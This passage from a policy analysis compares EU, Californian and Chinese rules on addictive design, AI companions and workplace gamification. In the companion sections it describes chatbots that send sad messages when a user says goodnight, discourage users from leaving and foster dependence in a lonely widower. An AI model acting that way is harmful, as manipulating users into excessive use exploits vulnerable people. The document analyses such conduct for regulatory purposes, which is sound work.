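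She finds that reasoning hard to accept, because people may enjoy a service without wanting its owner to continually test ways to keep them there. She also expects the switches to end up like cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that the public blamed the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, likewise warns that one of the rules could become the new cookie banner in practice, and notes that some of the limits would protect only minors. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted consumers to opt in to such features. That figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action.

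An invented example shows why the default matters. An app has a million users, 400,000 of whom would rather not have autoplay, and only one user in ten ever changes a setting. If autoplay starts switched on, 360,000 people keep a feature they do not want. If it starts switched off, 540,000 go without a feature they would like. But the company has every reason to tell that second group about the switch, and if nine in ten of them then turned autoplay on, only 54,000 would miss out. It has no similar reason to tell people how to turn autoplay off. Default-off therefore leaves the job of informing users to the company, which gains from doing it. The case for default-off also depends on how much worse an unwanted feature is than a missing one, and for someone losing sleep it may be much worse.

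Some addictive features might be illegal under the general ban even when users can switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to settle this so that companies cannot use the off switch as a defence. The Commission should do so, because users who have not found the setting have not consented to the features it controls.

It is unclear what the switch would do in an AI companion. A learner can turn off streaks in a language app and still have the course, but if the chatbot's affection is what encourages excessive use, turning it off removes most of the product. A switch for unprompted messages, or for replies that discourage the user from leaving, would be more useful.

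Sibony and colleagues, who specialise in consumer law, welcome the proposal's delegated acts, having argued for such a mechanism before, but want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, not just the digital part. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a constitutional argument over this power, because under the EU treaties only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. For engagement, the power would be an advantage over the AI Act, because the Commission could respond to a new technique without a new law, whereas it cannot add a ninth area to the AI Act's Annex III.

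Commentators disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerability. The directive refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the proposal would add any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the idea that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, because exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can affect how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and companies can detect these states and adapt to them. A recently bereaved user would probably meet the new test, but one who was merely tired at 23:30 probably would not. Loneliness could arguably meet it, whereas it does not count under the Article 5 ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

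Industry's main objection, which ITIF makes, is that the definition's terms, "compulsive" and "excessive" use, might also apply to reading a good novel. This is a stronger objection to a ban than to a switch. If Article 17 covered a harmless puzzle app, its developer would have to add a setting but could keep the feature. This also answers part of Benchimol's complaint about gamified walking apps, made before the proposal came out, because WeWard could keep its streaks for users who wanted them. A small developer would still have to build and maintain the controls, and according to the blog, 12 months is short for redesigning interfaces across the whole consumer internet.

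For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's 3% for breaching high-risk duties. That power depends on a separate proposal to reform how consumer authorities cooperate, which Parliament and the Council would also have to pass.

### The laws compared

The table sets these laws beside a high-risk entry for engagement systems, which remains hypothetical.

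| Rule | Who has duties | AI required? | Before or after release | Whom it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk entry | Providers and deployers of the listed systems | Yes | Both | Adults and minors | No entry; Annex III duties start in December 2027 |
| DSA, Articles 25 and 28 | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | No | Continuing design duties, no formal assessment before release | Everyone under Article 25, minors under Article 28 | In force |
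| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | No | Both | Adults and minors | In force |
| UCPD | All businesses dealing with consumers | No | Authorities usually act after release | Consumers of all ages | In force |
| KIDS Act, Article 9 | Social media and video-sharing platforms | No | Continuing design duty | Minors | Proposed |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Providers of companions and general chatbots that minors can use | Yes | Both, with less monitoring for small firms | Minors | Proposed |
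| Digital Fairness Act | All businesses dealing with consumers | No | Continuing design duties | Consumers of all ages, with some rules for minors only | Proposed |

Most of the alternatives apply whether or not a feature uses AI, which is their greatest advantage. A consumer authority could examine autoplay, a streak counter and a treasure chest with fixed odds together with the model that times the reminders. An inspector enforcing the high-risk rules would examine only the model, because the AI Act does not cover the other features.

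A high-risk label would mainly add a duty to check for harm before release, for products that are neither very large platforms nor chatbots open to minors. No law in the table requires the maker of an adult game, or of a companion with verified adult users, to find out before launch whether the product harms people. Consumer authorities can demand documents during an investigation, but those will include a study of harm only if someone has already done one. The label would also require the provider to record what it had trained the system to maximise.

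Overlapping laws are also a problem. Galissaire warns that the same feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law, with different authorities in charge. Under the proposals, an AI companion on a social network that teenagers use might already have to follow all four. A high-risk entry would add requirements under the AI Act, and supporters would have to explain why that was better than amending one of the other laws.

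### Adults and their companions

Adults who use AI companions have the least protection of any group in this debate. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no specific framework for companions and that very few countries had proposed laws on them. The KIDS Act, if it becomes law, would change this for minors only.

Suppose a recently widowed man of 60 talks to an AI companion for four hours a day, has stopped seeing his friends, and gets a sad message whenever he says goodnight. The DSA generally does not cover his private conversation. The KIDS Act would not protect him once the provider had confirmed his age. Article 5 of the AI Act would apply only if significant harm were reasonably likely. Consumer law could apply to the sad messages, especially if they appeared when he tried to cancel a subscription, but an authority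 would first have to find out about them and then show that they impaired his decision. The Digital Fairness Act might give him a switch, but he does not want to use one.

Data protection law is a partial substitute for high-risk classification. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million, mainly because it had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no proper age checks. A companion chatbot that fixed both problems could still make people just as dependent.

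Whether legislators should fill this gap is a separate question. The man may be happier with the companion than without it, and month-long trials have found no average harm to adults. A government would need a better reason than unease to inspect whom adults talk to and for how long. But requiring the company to study the effects of its own product would not intrude on users' private lives. Legislators could impose this duty through a high-risk entry or a version of Article 14 without the age limit. The second might be simpler, since providers would already have built the tests and the supervisors would be the same.

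### Games at work

None of the consumer laws helps workers. According to its explanatory memorandum, the Digital Fairness Act covers addictive design only where it counts as a practice between a business and consumers, and a courier is not the delivery company's customer.

Employers use many of the same techniques. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Uber showed drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings target, and offered drivers their next ride before the current one ended, much as a video service queues the next episode. Annex III covers AI that sets pay or evaluates workers, but not prompts that drivers can ignore without consequences.

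The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, partly fills that gap. It requires labour platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' physical and mental health and safety, and forbids them to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A prompt that kept tired drivers on the road could well breach that rule. But the health and safety provisions protect only people with an employment relationship, and many couriers and drivers are self-employed. The directive also applies only to labour platforms, so workers offered an optional points game in an ordinary warehouse would have to rely on general health and safety law unless the game's AI also evaluated them.

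This gap is narrower than the one for companions, and easier to close within the AI Act. Employment is already one of the eight areas, so a delegated act could add AI that personalises incentives or prompts to lengthen working time, if the Commission could show an equivalent risk. Cases of drivers falling asleep at the wheel would be fairly persuasive evidence if someone could link them to the prompts.

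### California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, and must have a published procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

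The original bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed, so the enacted law addresses some of the worst results of engagement but does not restrict the objective of maximising it. The law does give injured users a right to sue, which the AI Act lacks. This may matter in practice because they need not wait for an authority to open a case.

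In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft would ban providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave an emotional conversation, and a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These protections would cover adults as well as children.

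The draft comes closer than the other rules discussed here to regulating the engagement objective itself. A company could still comply on paper by describing its goal as satisfaction or "meaningful sessions", as it could under an EU entry based on objectives. The security assessment would therefore matter more than the prohibition. The draft also has purposes that an EU law could not copy. It would require providers to intervene when a user appeared to be in an extreme emotional state, so they would have to monitor how people feel in private conversations. It also includes controls on political content.
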